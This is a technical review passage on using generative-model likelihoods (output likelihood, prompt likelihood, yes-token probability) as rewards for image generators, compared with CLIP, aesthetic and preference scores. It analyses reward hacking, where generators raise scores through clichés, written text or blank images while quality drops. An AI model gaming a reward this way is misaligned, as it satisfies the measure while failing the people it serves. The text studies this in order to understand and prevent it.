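# Limits of using generative model likelihoods as rewards for images, video and other non-text outputs

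## What a likelihood reward is, and how it differs from other image scores

Image and video generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into pictures. Developers first train them on large collections of captioned images, then often train them again to raise an automatic measure of quality. This measure is called the reward, and the generator being trained is called the policy. (In robotics, the policy is the controller, and the reward may come from camera frames of what the robot did.) For several years, the usual image rewards have come from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and from predictors of human taste built on it. A newer kind, the likelihood reward, is the probability that a generative model assigns to the image, or to some text given the image. Generators have a long record of raising CLIP-like scores without making better pictures. Likelihood rewards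 have only a short record, so it matters how much the experience with CLIP-like scores can predict about them.

### How a generative model assigns a probability

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a generative model as a network that learns a probability distribution over data such as images, text or audio, so that it can produce new examples resembling its training data. The type of model determines whether the probability of a particular example can be computed.

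Autoregressive models make it easy. They treat data as a sequence of tokens (pieces of words in text, coded patches in images) and predict each token from the ones before it. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Each factor is a distribution over a fixed vocabulary that sums to one, so the total likelihood is exact. Language models work this way, as do most vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and assign probabilities to words.

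Diffusion models, and their close relatives the flow-matching models, lie behind most of the successful image and video generators. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps, and at no step does the network put out a probability for the finished picture. One way round this is to add up, over all the noise levels, a variational bound, a quantity that the true log-likelihood cannot fall below. The other is to treat generation as a smooth flow in which a velocity field $v$ carries noise at time 0 to an image at time 1. The log-density of the image is then

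$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(x_t, t)\, dt.$$

The calculation runs the flow backwards from the image $x_1$ to the noise $x_0$ it would have come from, takes the log-density of the noise distribution there, and subtracts the amount by which the flow spreads out nearby points on the way to the image. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that one accurate value takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, and proposes a method that cuts this about a hundredfold. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) points out that even the full calculation is usually approximate, because both the network and the numerical solution of the equation are approximations.

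### Three likelihood rewards and one picture

Suppose the prompt $c$ is "two cats on a red sofa" and the generator returns $x$, a sharp, well-lit photograph of five cats on a red sofa.

Output likelihood is the log-probability, or log-density, that a model gives the image itself:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \log p(x) \quad\text{or}\quad \log p(x \mid c).$$

The first version does not use the prompt, so the five-cat photograph would get the same score if the prompt had asked for a lighthouse. The second version does use the prompt, but it still scores the whole image. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels has 786,432 values, most of them for sofa, wall and fur, and it is hard to tell in advance how much three extra cats would change the total.

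Prompt likelihood turns the conditioning around. It is the log-probability that a vision-language model gives the original prompt once it has the image as input, usually averaged over the prompt's $T$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x).$$

As an invented example, suppose the prompt is "two cats on a red sofa", each word is one token, and the picture shows five cats. The model gives "two" a probability of only 0.05, and gives "cats", "on", "a", "red" and "sofa" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The reward is then about −0.74. If the picture had the right number of cats, so that "two" got 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the reward would be about −0.35. One wrong word lowers the reward a lot here, but would lower it much less in a prompt of two hundred words. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly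 this case, scoring a prompt for two cats against images of five, and found that the drop came mainly from the word "Two". Its reward, SpectraReward, is the formula above. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity, with an instruction such as "Describe this image in detail" placed before the prompt.

The average also depends on how predictable the prompt's English is, regardless of the picture. Huang and colleagues argue that this does no harm as long as training only compares images made for the same prompt, because the prompt's predictability is then constant and cancels out.

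Answer-token probability comes from a direct question. The vision-language model gets the image and something like "Does this image show two cats on a red sofa?", and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes", often rescaled so that "yes" and "no" together make one:

$$R_{\text{ans}} = \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid x, c)}{p(\text{yes} \mid x, c) + p(\text{no} \mid x, c)}.$$

If "yes" gets 0.3 and "no" gets 0.6, the five-cat photograph gets a reward of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to detect malformed images. There the question is whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the share that goes to "no". The score depends on a single token, so it doesn't show which part of the prompt the image got wrong. It also depends on how the question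 is worded.

### CLIP, aesthetic predictors and preference models

Most other image scores descend from CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network turns the image into a vector and another turns the text into one. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. A CLIP score is that similarity for a given image and prompt. The team had started with a network that predicted the words of each caption, which is very nearly what prompt likelihood measures, but dropped it mostly for efficiency. A 63-million-parameter language model learned to recognise standard image categories three times more slowly than a simple baseline that ignored word order, and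 changing the baseline's objective from prediction to matching made it another four times as efficient. Earlier work had also suggested that matching can produce better representations. CLIP scores became rewards because they take little compute, need no human labels and work for any picture with any caption. However, Liu and colleagues call them too coarse to capture counting, spatial relations or which attribute belongs to which object, so five cats on the red sofa might score about as well as two.

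An aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt. The best-known one comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a simple linear model that takes an image's CLIP vector and predicts how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann chose it over other small networks with slightly lower errors because the images it ranked highest looked best to him. It was first used to filter training images, and the team behind the first Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, trained on images it rated 5 or higher. It became a reward because it condenses human ratings into one number that takes almost no computation, and Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, were among those who used it that way.

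In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's 428,632 training images. About 60% came from an English-language photography contest site, and most of the rest were generated pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, typically with one rating per image. When they ran the predictor on paintings, 208 of 214 street scenes by Edouard Cortès scored 6.5 or more, but only one of 762 works by Picasso did. A generator trained against this predictor therefore learns a rather specific taste, even if it never exploits the scores.

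Preference models learn from choices between two images made for the same prompt. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which people typed a prompt, got two images and picked one. They then adjusted CLIP on 583,747 such examples. The score keeps CLIP's form, an inner product of text and image vectors times a constant, and training fits it so that

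$$\hat p(\text{first image preferred}) = \frac{e^{s(c,x_1)}}{e^{s(c,x_1)} + e^{s(c,x_2)}}$$

agrees with what people chose. On new prompts PickScore agreed with users 70.5% of the time. Plain CLIP managed 60.8%, and the aesthetic predictor 56.8%, which is exactly what random guessing gets under their scoring rule. Human annotators reached 68.0%, though they had to guess at what the person typing the prompt had in mind. Such results explain why preference models took over as rewards: they come closest to what users pick. The team also noticed that PickScore sometimes chose the prettier image over the more faithful one. HPS and ImageReward are similar models from the same period.

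The newer HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with a vision-language model and learns from 1.17 million comparisons, partly because earlier preference models had been trained mostly on images from older diffusion models. All of these preference models estimate the probability that a person prefers one picture to another. They do not count as likelihood rewards, because no generative model has assigned a probability to the picture or to the prompt. The distinction is less clear when developers fine-tune a vision-language model on human judgements and use the probability it assigns to the answer "yes" as the score, since the result is close to a preference model.

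### Three ways to push a score up

The mildest way to use a reward is to generate $n$ images, score them and keep the best. This leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so a flaw in the score can do damage only if one of the $n$ candidates happens to exploit it. Kirstain and colleagues used this method, varying the random seed and adding stock phrases to the prompt. Human raters preferred the image with the highest PickScore to an ordinary sample 71.4% of the time, and to the aesthetic predictor's top-scoring image 85.1% of the time.

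Policy-gradient reinforcement learning changes the weights. The generator samples images, the reward scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. In the notation of Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such methods for language models, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid c)\big],$$

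where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and the advantage $\hat A$ measures how much better an image did than some baseline. In GRPO, a popular variant, the baseline is the group: the policy makes, say, sixteen images for the cat prompt, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The formula contains a log-likelihood whatever the reward is, and this is easy to confuse with a likelihood reward. Here it is the policy's own probability for what it has just made, and the reward only decides whether that probability goes up or down. For diffusion models it is also a quantity nobody can compute exactly, which is why Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as a separate action with a known probability.

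A third approach, used by ReFL and DRaFT, follows the reward's own gradient. CLIP-like scores are differentiable, so these methods can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score and use that to update the generator's weights. This is quick, but Hong and colleagues report that researchers suspect it is also the easiest approach to exploit, because training directly uses information about which tiny changes affect the score. Prompt likelihood and answer-token probability are also differentiable in the image, so the same worry applies to them in principle. For a diffusion model's output likelihood, the gradient calculation would have to run back through those hundreds of evaluations.

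Any of these methods can produce reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while what the designers wanted stays the same or gets worse. For images, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) gives a testable version, in which the scores rise but people judge the pictures to be worse. Detecting this requires a held-out measure, meaning a benchmark or human judgement that played no part in the reward.

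The standard brake is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,c)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator before this round of training and $\beta$ sets the price. The ideal solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{R(x,c)/\beta}$. An image that the starting model would almost never make therefore needs a very high reward to become common, and the smaller $\beta$ is, the less the starting model counts. The penalty puts a price on distance of every kind, good or bad.

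It also has an odd family resemblance to one of the rewards it might restrain. Written out, the penalty term equals

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)] + \beta\, H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is. The first half is an output likelihood reward, with the starting model as the judge. In a KL penalty it always comes together with a bonus for variety. Used alone as a reward, it does not.

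### Why experience with text transfers only in part

Language-model researchers have used likelihood rewards for longer, mostly with good results, though these may not carry over to images. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest test. A model gets a question $p$ and writes out its reasoning $z$. The reward is $\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p, z)$, the log-probability it then gives to the dataset's reference answer $a^\star$. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this reward raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 17.1% to 43.3%, compared with 42.7% for the usual reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. These scores come from choosing the most likely token at every step; with random sampling, the likelihood reward did worse than the usual one. *GeneralThinker* (2026) and *RLPR* (2025)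 use the same design, replacing the model's written answer with the reference answer and scoring that. *RLPR* averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, because the product proved too sensitive to minor differences in wording, such as synonyms.

In all three, the scored text is fixed and correct, and the policy cannot change it. Output likelihood has no such fixed reference, because the policy produces the output being scored. The most similar rewards for text score a model's confidence in its own answers without checking them against a reference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe those rewards as prone to reward hacking and to a collapse in diversity. Yang and colleagues similarly say that rewards in general are more open to exploitation the less they depend on independent evidence.

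Prompt likelihood looks much more like the text case. It scores a fixed text, the prompt, given something the policy produced, just as the text reward scores a fixed answer given reasoning the policy wrote. In text, the policy does change its reasoning to suit the reward. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on long mathematical proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, and the result was no better than ordinary training on the proofs without reasoning. Few people mind what the reasoning looks like if the answer is right, but with images, the part the policy can change is the product itself. A strange picture that makes "two cats on a red sofa" very probable is a bad picture, and there is no further answer to check it against.

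A second difference is whether the scoring model learns. In the text experiments, the scoring model is the policy itself, so part of each update directly teaches it the reference answer, much as supervised training would. An image reward usually comes from a separate, frozen model, so the generator can only change the image. Answer-token probability works the same way, but the fixed text is even less informative because it is one word, the same for every prompt.

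The text results give fair reason to think that a likelihood can provide a useful training signal, but they are a poor guide to what happens when an image generator is trained to raise one. CLIP is the closer precedent, because image generators have been optimized to raise CLIP scores for years. Prompt likelihood and answer-token probability resemble CLIP scores in that all three use a network trained on images and text to score how well a picture fits some words. Whatever causes one such network to score an image wrongly may also affect another. Output likelihood without a prompt doesn't involve text, so it should fail in other ways.

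## Theory: how far CLIP scores and likelihoods measure the same thing

CLIP scores and prompt likelihood both measure how well an image fits a prompt. Mathematically, if a CLIP model and a vision-language model had both learned the same data perfectly, they would rank any set of images for a given prompt in the same order. Prompt likelihood would therefore share any fault that CLIP would keep even after perfect training.

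### The ideal CLIP score

CLIP learns by solving matching problems. Take a caption $c$ and $N$ images, one of which came with that caption on the internet, while the others are random picks from the dataset. The network gives each image a score $s(x_i,c)$ and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{s(x_i,c)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(x_j,c)}}.$$

Training raises $\log q_i$ for the true match. In CLIP, the score $s$ is the cosine similarity multiplied by a learned scale. Radford and colleagues trained it on batches of 32,768 pairs.

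A derivation by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gives the score that would do best at this. Their own network matched, for instance, a stretch of speech with what came next, but the argument holds for any kind of pair. Suppose image $i$ is the true match. Then $x_i$ is a draw from $p(x \mid c)$, and every other image is a draw from $p(x)$. Before anyone looks at them, all $N$ images are equally likely to be the match, so Bayes' rule gives

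$$P(i \mid x_1,\dots,x_N,c) = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)\prod_{l\neq i}p(x_l)}{\sum_j p(x_j \mid c)\prod_{l\neq j}p(x_l)} = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j \mid c)/p(x_j)}.$$

The second step divides top and bottom by the product of all the $p(x_l)$. A log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so $e^{s(x,c)}$ has to be proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, however many images there are. Taking logarithms, and using Bayes' rule again to turn the ratio round,

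$$s^\star(x,c) = \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} + a(c) = \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c) + a(c).$$

Here $a(c)$ can be any function of the caption, because it adds the same amount to every image's score and cancels in the division. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) gives the result more briefly, as the log-probability of the text given the image plus an arbitrary function of the text, which absorbs $\log p(c)$.

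CLIP's training also sets the problem the other way round, with one image and $N$ captions. The same argument then leaves a function of the image free, $b(x)$, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes. On its own this would be a serious defect in a reward. A score could include a bonus for blue skies at no cost in training, and a generator trained on that score would fill its pictures with sky. But one score has to solve both problems, so $a(c)$ must equal $b(x)$ for every caption and every image, which only a constant can do. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state the result for CLIP's two-way loss:

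$$s^\star(x,c) = \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c) + \text{constant}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the caption, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if captions were assigned to images at random.

### One order for both scores

The first term of the ideal CLIP score is the prompt likelihood, before any averaging over tokens. The second term depends only on the prompt, so for a fixed prompt, the ideal CLIP score and the ideal prompt likelihood differ by the same amount for every image.

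Suppose a prompt has probability $10^{-6}$ as a caption in general, $10^{-3}$ given image A and $10^{-4}$ given image B. The log prompt likelihoods are −6.9 for A and −9.2 for B. The pointwise mutual informations are $\log(10^{-3}/10^{-6}) = 6.9$ and $\log(10^{-4}/10^{-6}) = 4.6$. A leads by 2.3 nats (natural-log units) on both measures. This gap is easy to overlook in CLIP scores, which are usually reported as cosine similarities without the learned scale. Radford and colleagues capped that scale at 100, and at that cap a tenfold difference in probability corresponds to a difference of only 0.023 in cosine similarity.

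GRPO removes even these differences of scale, because it standardises the rewards within each prompt's group. This cancels any constant added to all of them and any number that divides them all, such as the token count. An ideal CLIP model and an ideal vision-language model would therefore give a generator the same training signal. The same cancellation let Huang and colleagues leave $\log p(c)$ out of SpectraReward. Subtracting it would have turned their reward into pointwise mutual information, but would have mattered only for comparing rewards across prompts.

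*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the subtraction matters greatly for choosing between captions. The paper matches images with texts using the average token probability of a caption given an image, which is essentially prompt likelihood. This raw score tends to favour common sentences. For a picture of people posing in a kitchen, it may rank a caption about people cooking there above the correct one, because kitchen captions mention cooking more often. Dividing by an estimate of $p(c)$, obtained by showing the model images of pure noise, raised the share of COCO photographs whose correct caption ranked first from 19.7% to 46.2%.

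They also used Winoground, a benchmark of paired images whose two captions contain the same words in a different order. With a stronger model, LLaVA-1.5, the correction raised the score for choosing captions from 36.3 to 44.3. The score for choosing images, the task that resembles a reward, stayed at 37.0 because dividing by $p(c)$ cannot reorder images for a fixed caption.

### The extra term in output likelihood

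Output likelihood needs one more term. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \big[\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c)\big] + \log p(x).$$

The bracket is the ideal CLIP score up to a constant. The last term measures how probable the image is regardless of the prompt, and adds a separate bias. Suppose image B from the example is a plain picture whose unconditional log-density is 50 nats higher than A's. A's lead of 2.3 nats in the bracket then becomes a deficit of 47.7 nats in the total, although A fits the prompt ten times better.

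Gaps of that size are plausible. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while naming one of 1,024 categories takes only ten. They trained their network on the ratio $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$ partly so that it would not have to model every detail of the image. A reward based on output likelihood does depend on those details, and when there is no prompt, the reward is just $\log p(x)$.

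### Faults that better training would not remove

Two well-known concerns about CLIP-like rewards would apply even if the network estimated the reward perfectly.

Many CLIP models learned from images whose captions repeat words visible in the picture. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-reading model over LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion captioned images used to train many of these models. They found writing in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all the images, at least one visible word also appeared in the caption. Some of those matches may be only a word like "the", since the published matching procedure doesn't exclude common words. Still, about 15% of all caption words were legible in the picture, or about 30% counting near-matches. Much of this overlap comes from book covers, posters and advertisements, because people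 often caption a book cover, for example, with the book's title.

In data like these, a visible sentence is evidence about the caption. Suppose that one in a hundred photographs of a sheet of paper with "two cats on a red sofa" written on it has exactly those words as its caption. A good photograph of two cats on a red sofa could have any of a thousand captions, from "our new kittens" to the name of the furniture shop, so the probability of the exact prompt might be $10^{-3}$. The prompt's log-probability is then 2.3 nats higher for the photograph of the paper than for the photograph of the cats, and better training would only make the network rank the paper higher more reliably. When a typographic attack (written words that mislead a model) succeeds against a real CLIP model, part of the cause may be that the model has learned its captions well.

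The strength of this effect depends on the training captions. LAION includes only pairs that scored above 0.28 on OpenAI's CLIP, so if that model already favoured visible text, such text is less common on the web as a whole than in LAION. But a model trained on LAION learns the filtered frequencies. The effect should be weaker in a vision-language model trained on careful descriptions, such as "a sheet of paper with handwriting". Liu and colleagues put a request for a detailed description before the prompt, which may also help, since few detailed descriptions of a sheet of paper consist only of the words on it.

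The other suspicion is that these rewards produce clichés. Someone who types a prompt usually wants a typical draw from $p(x \mid c)$, a picture like the ones the prompt ordinarily describes. The image with the highest $p(c \mid x)$ is instead the one that leaves the least doubt about its caption. In an invented example, 95% of pictures captioned "a birthday party" show people standing about in a room, and 5% show a cake with candles, balloons and paper hats. Most pictures of people in rooms have nothing to do with birthdays, so the caption has a probability of 0.02 given the first kind of picture and 0.5 given the second. The log-probability reward is therefore higher for the rare kind by $\log 25$, or 3.2 nats. Unrestrained training would end with a generator that produces only the rare kind.

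A KL penalty slows this down without changing its direction. Start with a generator that makes the two kinds in the natural proportions, 95 to 5, and take the full log-probability as the reward. The ideal solution under the penalty multiplies each proportion by $p(c \mid x)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the paper hats rise from 5% to 57% of the output, and with $\beta = 0.5$ to 97%. (Averaging the reward over the prompt's tokens has the same effect as a larger $\beta$.) If the starting generator matches the data exactly, the general result is

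$$\pi(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta},$$

so the caption counts for more than it does in nature, and for more still as $\beta$ falls. For a birthday party this may be harmless, or even what the user had in mind. For "a doctor" it means a white coat and a stethoscope every time.

Vague prompts cause a related problem. Uesaka and colleagues mention that "a photo of dogs" and "a photo of poodles" can both describe the same picture. Since the two captions compete for probability, "a photo of dogs" is less likely given a picture of an unmistakable poodle than given one of a dog of no particular breed. The ideal score also ignores details that don't affect how people caption an image. If people caption a portrait the same way whether the hand in it has five fingers or six, $p(c \mid x)$ is the same for both, and the reward doesn't discourage the sixth finger.

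The ideal CLIP score and ideal prompt likelihood share all of these faults equally. Of the results on CLIP, these should carry over best to likelihoods, though the two kinds of model often learn from different captions.

### Errors that belong to CLIP, and errors that belong to language models

Real networks only approximate these quantities, and the two kinds do so differently. CLIP turns each image and each text into one vector before comparing them. Uesaka and colleagues show that this limits which scores CLIP can produce. Consider a table of the scores of $N$ images against $N$ captions. If the vectors have $d$ entries, the table has rank at most $d+1$, even after adding a constant to every score, so every row is a weighted sum of the same $d+1$ rows. The table of true pointwise mutual informations can have rank $N$. One common version of CLIP uses 512 numbers per vector, so for a million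 images and a million captions, about a billion numbers determine a trillion scores.

Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the limit comes from the size of the vectors, not from encoding image and text separately. Under mild conditions, a model that encodes them separately can approximate any joint distribution of images and texts arbitrarily closely if its vectors are long enough. The theorem doesn't give the required length or address the difficulties of learning from finite data.

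Stuart and Wolf only require the right score for each pairing of an image with a text, which is all a reward needs. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) uses a stricter definition of ideal that includes, among other things, conditions on how similar images should be to one another. Its conclusion that CLIP doesn't meet this definition, even with encoders that place every image and text as well as possible, therefore only appears to contradict Stuart and Wolf.

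It is hard to say how much the short vectors matter in practice. When Uesaka and colleagues replaced the single vector with a weighted set of vectors and trained on three million pairs, the average accuracy of simple classifiers built on the image features rose from 67.0% to 69.0% across 13 datasets. The gain is modest, but most of those datasets test only recognition of what kind of thing is in the picture, which one vector can probably represent. Counting objects, or identifying which of two objects is red, is a harder test.

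A vision-language model can use the image again for every word of the prompt, so it should be better at such things. Winoground results support this. On choosing the right image for each caption, prompt likelihood from LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.0, against 11.0 for CLIP and 25.0 for guessing. Comparisons on choosing captions are less trustworthy. On one part of another benchmark, SugarCrepe, CLIP was right 63.3% of the time and BLIP, a generative model, 91.0%. But BLIP still scored 77.1% when Lin, Chen and colleagues replaced the picture with noise, so much of its advantage came from favoring natural-sounding sentences, which doesn't help when the prompt is fixed.

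A model's knowledge of which words usually go together can make its likelihood a worse reward. Lin, Chen and colleagues found that correcting for how common a sentence is improved accuracy on the model's own training data, where an accurate estimate of $p(c \mid x)$ would need no correction. If a model predicts "sofa" mostly because "on a red" came before it, and only slightly because of the picture, then replacing the sofa with a red bench lowers the reward less than it should. CLIP doesn't have this weakness because it never predicts one word from another.

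If either kind of model's scores can be off by up to $\Delta$, it can rank two images in the wrong order whenever their true scores differ by less than $2\Delta$. For images A and B, errors of 1.15 nats in opposite directions are enough, which in CLIP at its maximum scale is 0.0115 of cosine similarity. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it favours images that the model scores too high. The derivation fixes the ideal score only for images that can occur in the training data, so $\Delta$ has no bound for images unlike any of those. The network still scores such images, but its training hasn't constrained those scores. Only experiments can show whether CLIP and a given vision-language model go wrong on the same strange images.

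### Scores that estimate something else

Answer-token probability is a likelihood in form only, because the "yes" it scores is a judgement about whether the image shows the prompt. An ideal judge says no to the sheet of paper with writing on it, and says yes with equal confidence to the paper hats and to the ordinary party. So neither of the faults described above belongs to the ideal version of this reward, and if a real model falls for written words, that is an error of estimation which better training could in principle correct. There is one exception. For a model that had learned only to tell true image–caption pairs from random ones, in equal numbers, the ideal odds of "yes" are

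$$\frac{p(\text{yes} \mid x,c)}{p(\text{no} \mid x,c)} = \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)},$$

and their logarithm is pointwise mutual information again. Most vision-language models learn to answer from questions and answers, so their "yes" should lie closer to judgement, but captioned web images are usually part of their training as well.

Preference models instead predict which images people will choose. If PickScore did this perfectly, it would rank a picture of a sheet of paper with the prompt written on it far below a decent photograph, because hardly anyone would pick the paper. The prediction target is the same whatever network the model is built on. *DiT-Reward* (2026) builds its reward on the internal features of an image generator, but trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected images, so it estimates preference rather than the generator's likelihood.

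Aesthetic predictors are even further from prompt likelihood, because they ignore the prompt and no step of the derivation applies to them. A generator that learns to raise its aesthetic score with golden light and soft backgrounds has exploited a regularity in people's ratings. That gives no reason to expect that optimizing prompt likelihood would produce the same pictures. The only link is that the predictor is built on the CLIP image encoder. Images that the encoder represents poorly may cause errors in both CLIP scores and aesthetic scores, and perhaps also in a vision-language model that uses a similar encoder.

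## Theory and measurement: why the most probable image is not a good one

Of the likelihood rewards, only output likelihood includes $\log p(x)$, the probability of the image regardless of the prompt. Raising it does not reliably make an image look more like a photograph, even if the model has learned what photographs look like. In one or two dimensions, the most probable point usually resembles what the model generates, but an image has thousands of dimensions, and there the single most probable image can be one that the model would practically never generate. Researchers who have searched for the most probable images in real models have mostly found blank, blurry or cartoon-like ones.

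### Where samples lie in high dimensions

The simplest example is a standard Gaussian, in which every value follows its own bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so take 3,072 dimensions and let 0 stand for mid-grey. The log-density of an image $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 - \tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

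where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance from the centre. It is highest at the centre itself, where every pixel is mid-grey. But the square of each value averages 1, so $\lVert x\rVert^2$ adds up to about 3,072, and a sample lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the centre. That distance barely varies from one sample to the next (its standard deviation is 0.7). Practically every sample therefore looks like television static. Yet the blank grey image has a log-density 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than a typical sample, which makes it about $10^{667}$ times as dense.

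Samples rarely fall near the centre because the volume there is so small. Halving the distance to the centre multiplies the density by about $10^{500}$, but it divides the volume by $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$.

Statisticians call the region where samples fall the typical set. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the usual definition, which is the set of points whose log-density, averaged over a batch, is close to the average for the whole distribution. In the Gaussian example, the log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The grey image's log-density is 39 standard deviations above the mean, so the image is far outside the typical set. A developer who wanted more static like the training data and used $\log p(x)$ as the reward would give the highest reward to the grey image.

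Autoregressive models assign probabilities to tokens rather than densities, but their most probable output can also be unlike a typical sample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 3,072 tosses is all heads, although nearly every real sequence has around 1,843 heads.

### What a KL penalty does to this reward

Suppose the starting model's own log-density $\log p$ is the reward, and a KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to that model. As before, the ideal policy is proportional to the starting distribution times $e^{R(x)/\beta}$. With $R(x) = \log p(x)$, that factor equals $p(x)^{1/\beta}$, so the best policy is

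$$\pi^\star(x) \propto p(x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, state the same result for text and call the process sharpening.

Raising a standard Gaussian to the power $k$ gives another Gaussian with variance $1/k$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the power is 11, so the variance falls by a factor of 11 and the typical radius drops from 55.4 to $\sqrt{3072/11} \approx 17$. The policy still makes static, but with less than a third of the contrast. With $\beta = 0.01$ the radius is 5.5. Even a seemingly very cautious setting of $\beta = 10$ reduces it to 52.8, more than three standard deviations inside the original shell.

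The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, though. Researchers often divide an image's log-likelihood by the number of dimensions. Dividing by 3,072 here would make the power only 1.003 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the radius would move by less than 0.1. GRPO cancels this division because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In this example the standard deviation also shrinks as the samples move inward, so the standardised reward pushes harder as training goes on.

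Sharpening can still be useful for language models. Huang, Block and colleagues had seven language models write 50 answers per question on six sets of tasks, and kept the answer with the highest likelihood. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at every step. On a set of mathematics problems, one small model's correct answers had noticeably higher likelihoods than its wrong ones. High likelihood is partly a sign of correctness in that setting, whereas in an image it is mostly a sign that the image contains little detail.

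### Why plain pictures have high densities

A single Gaussian contains only one kind of image, while real collections contain many. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, give a short calculation for that case. Suppose images of kind $i$ make up a share $f_i$ of the data and spread evenly over a volume $V_i$, so that their density is $f_i/V_i$. In $d$ dimensions the volume grows roughly as $r_i^d$, where $r_i$ measures how much such images vary along each dimension. Then

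$$\log p = \log f_i - d\log r_i.$$

An image category's share of a collection contributes one term to its log-likelihood, while its variation contributes a term for each of the $d$ dimensions. In an invented collection, 99% of the images are street markets and 1% are clear skies, and the skies vary half as much as the markets along each of 3,072 dimensions. Rarity lowers the skies' log-likelihood by 4.6 nats relative to the markets, but their smaller variation raises it by $3072 \log 2$, or 2,129 nats, so using output likelihood as a reward favors skies.

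A KL penalty doesn't keep the policy producing markets here. With $\beta = 10$, the best policy still favours skies over markets by 208 nats, so it would almost never produce a market again. The penalty is suited to reward differences of a few nats, but the differences here are in the thousands.

### Coordinates and mixtures

A density also depends on the format of the image. Le Lan and Dinh build their argument on the standard formula for a change of variables. If a function $f$ converts images to another format without losing information, the density in the new format is

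$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|}.$$

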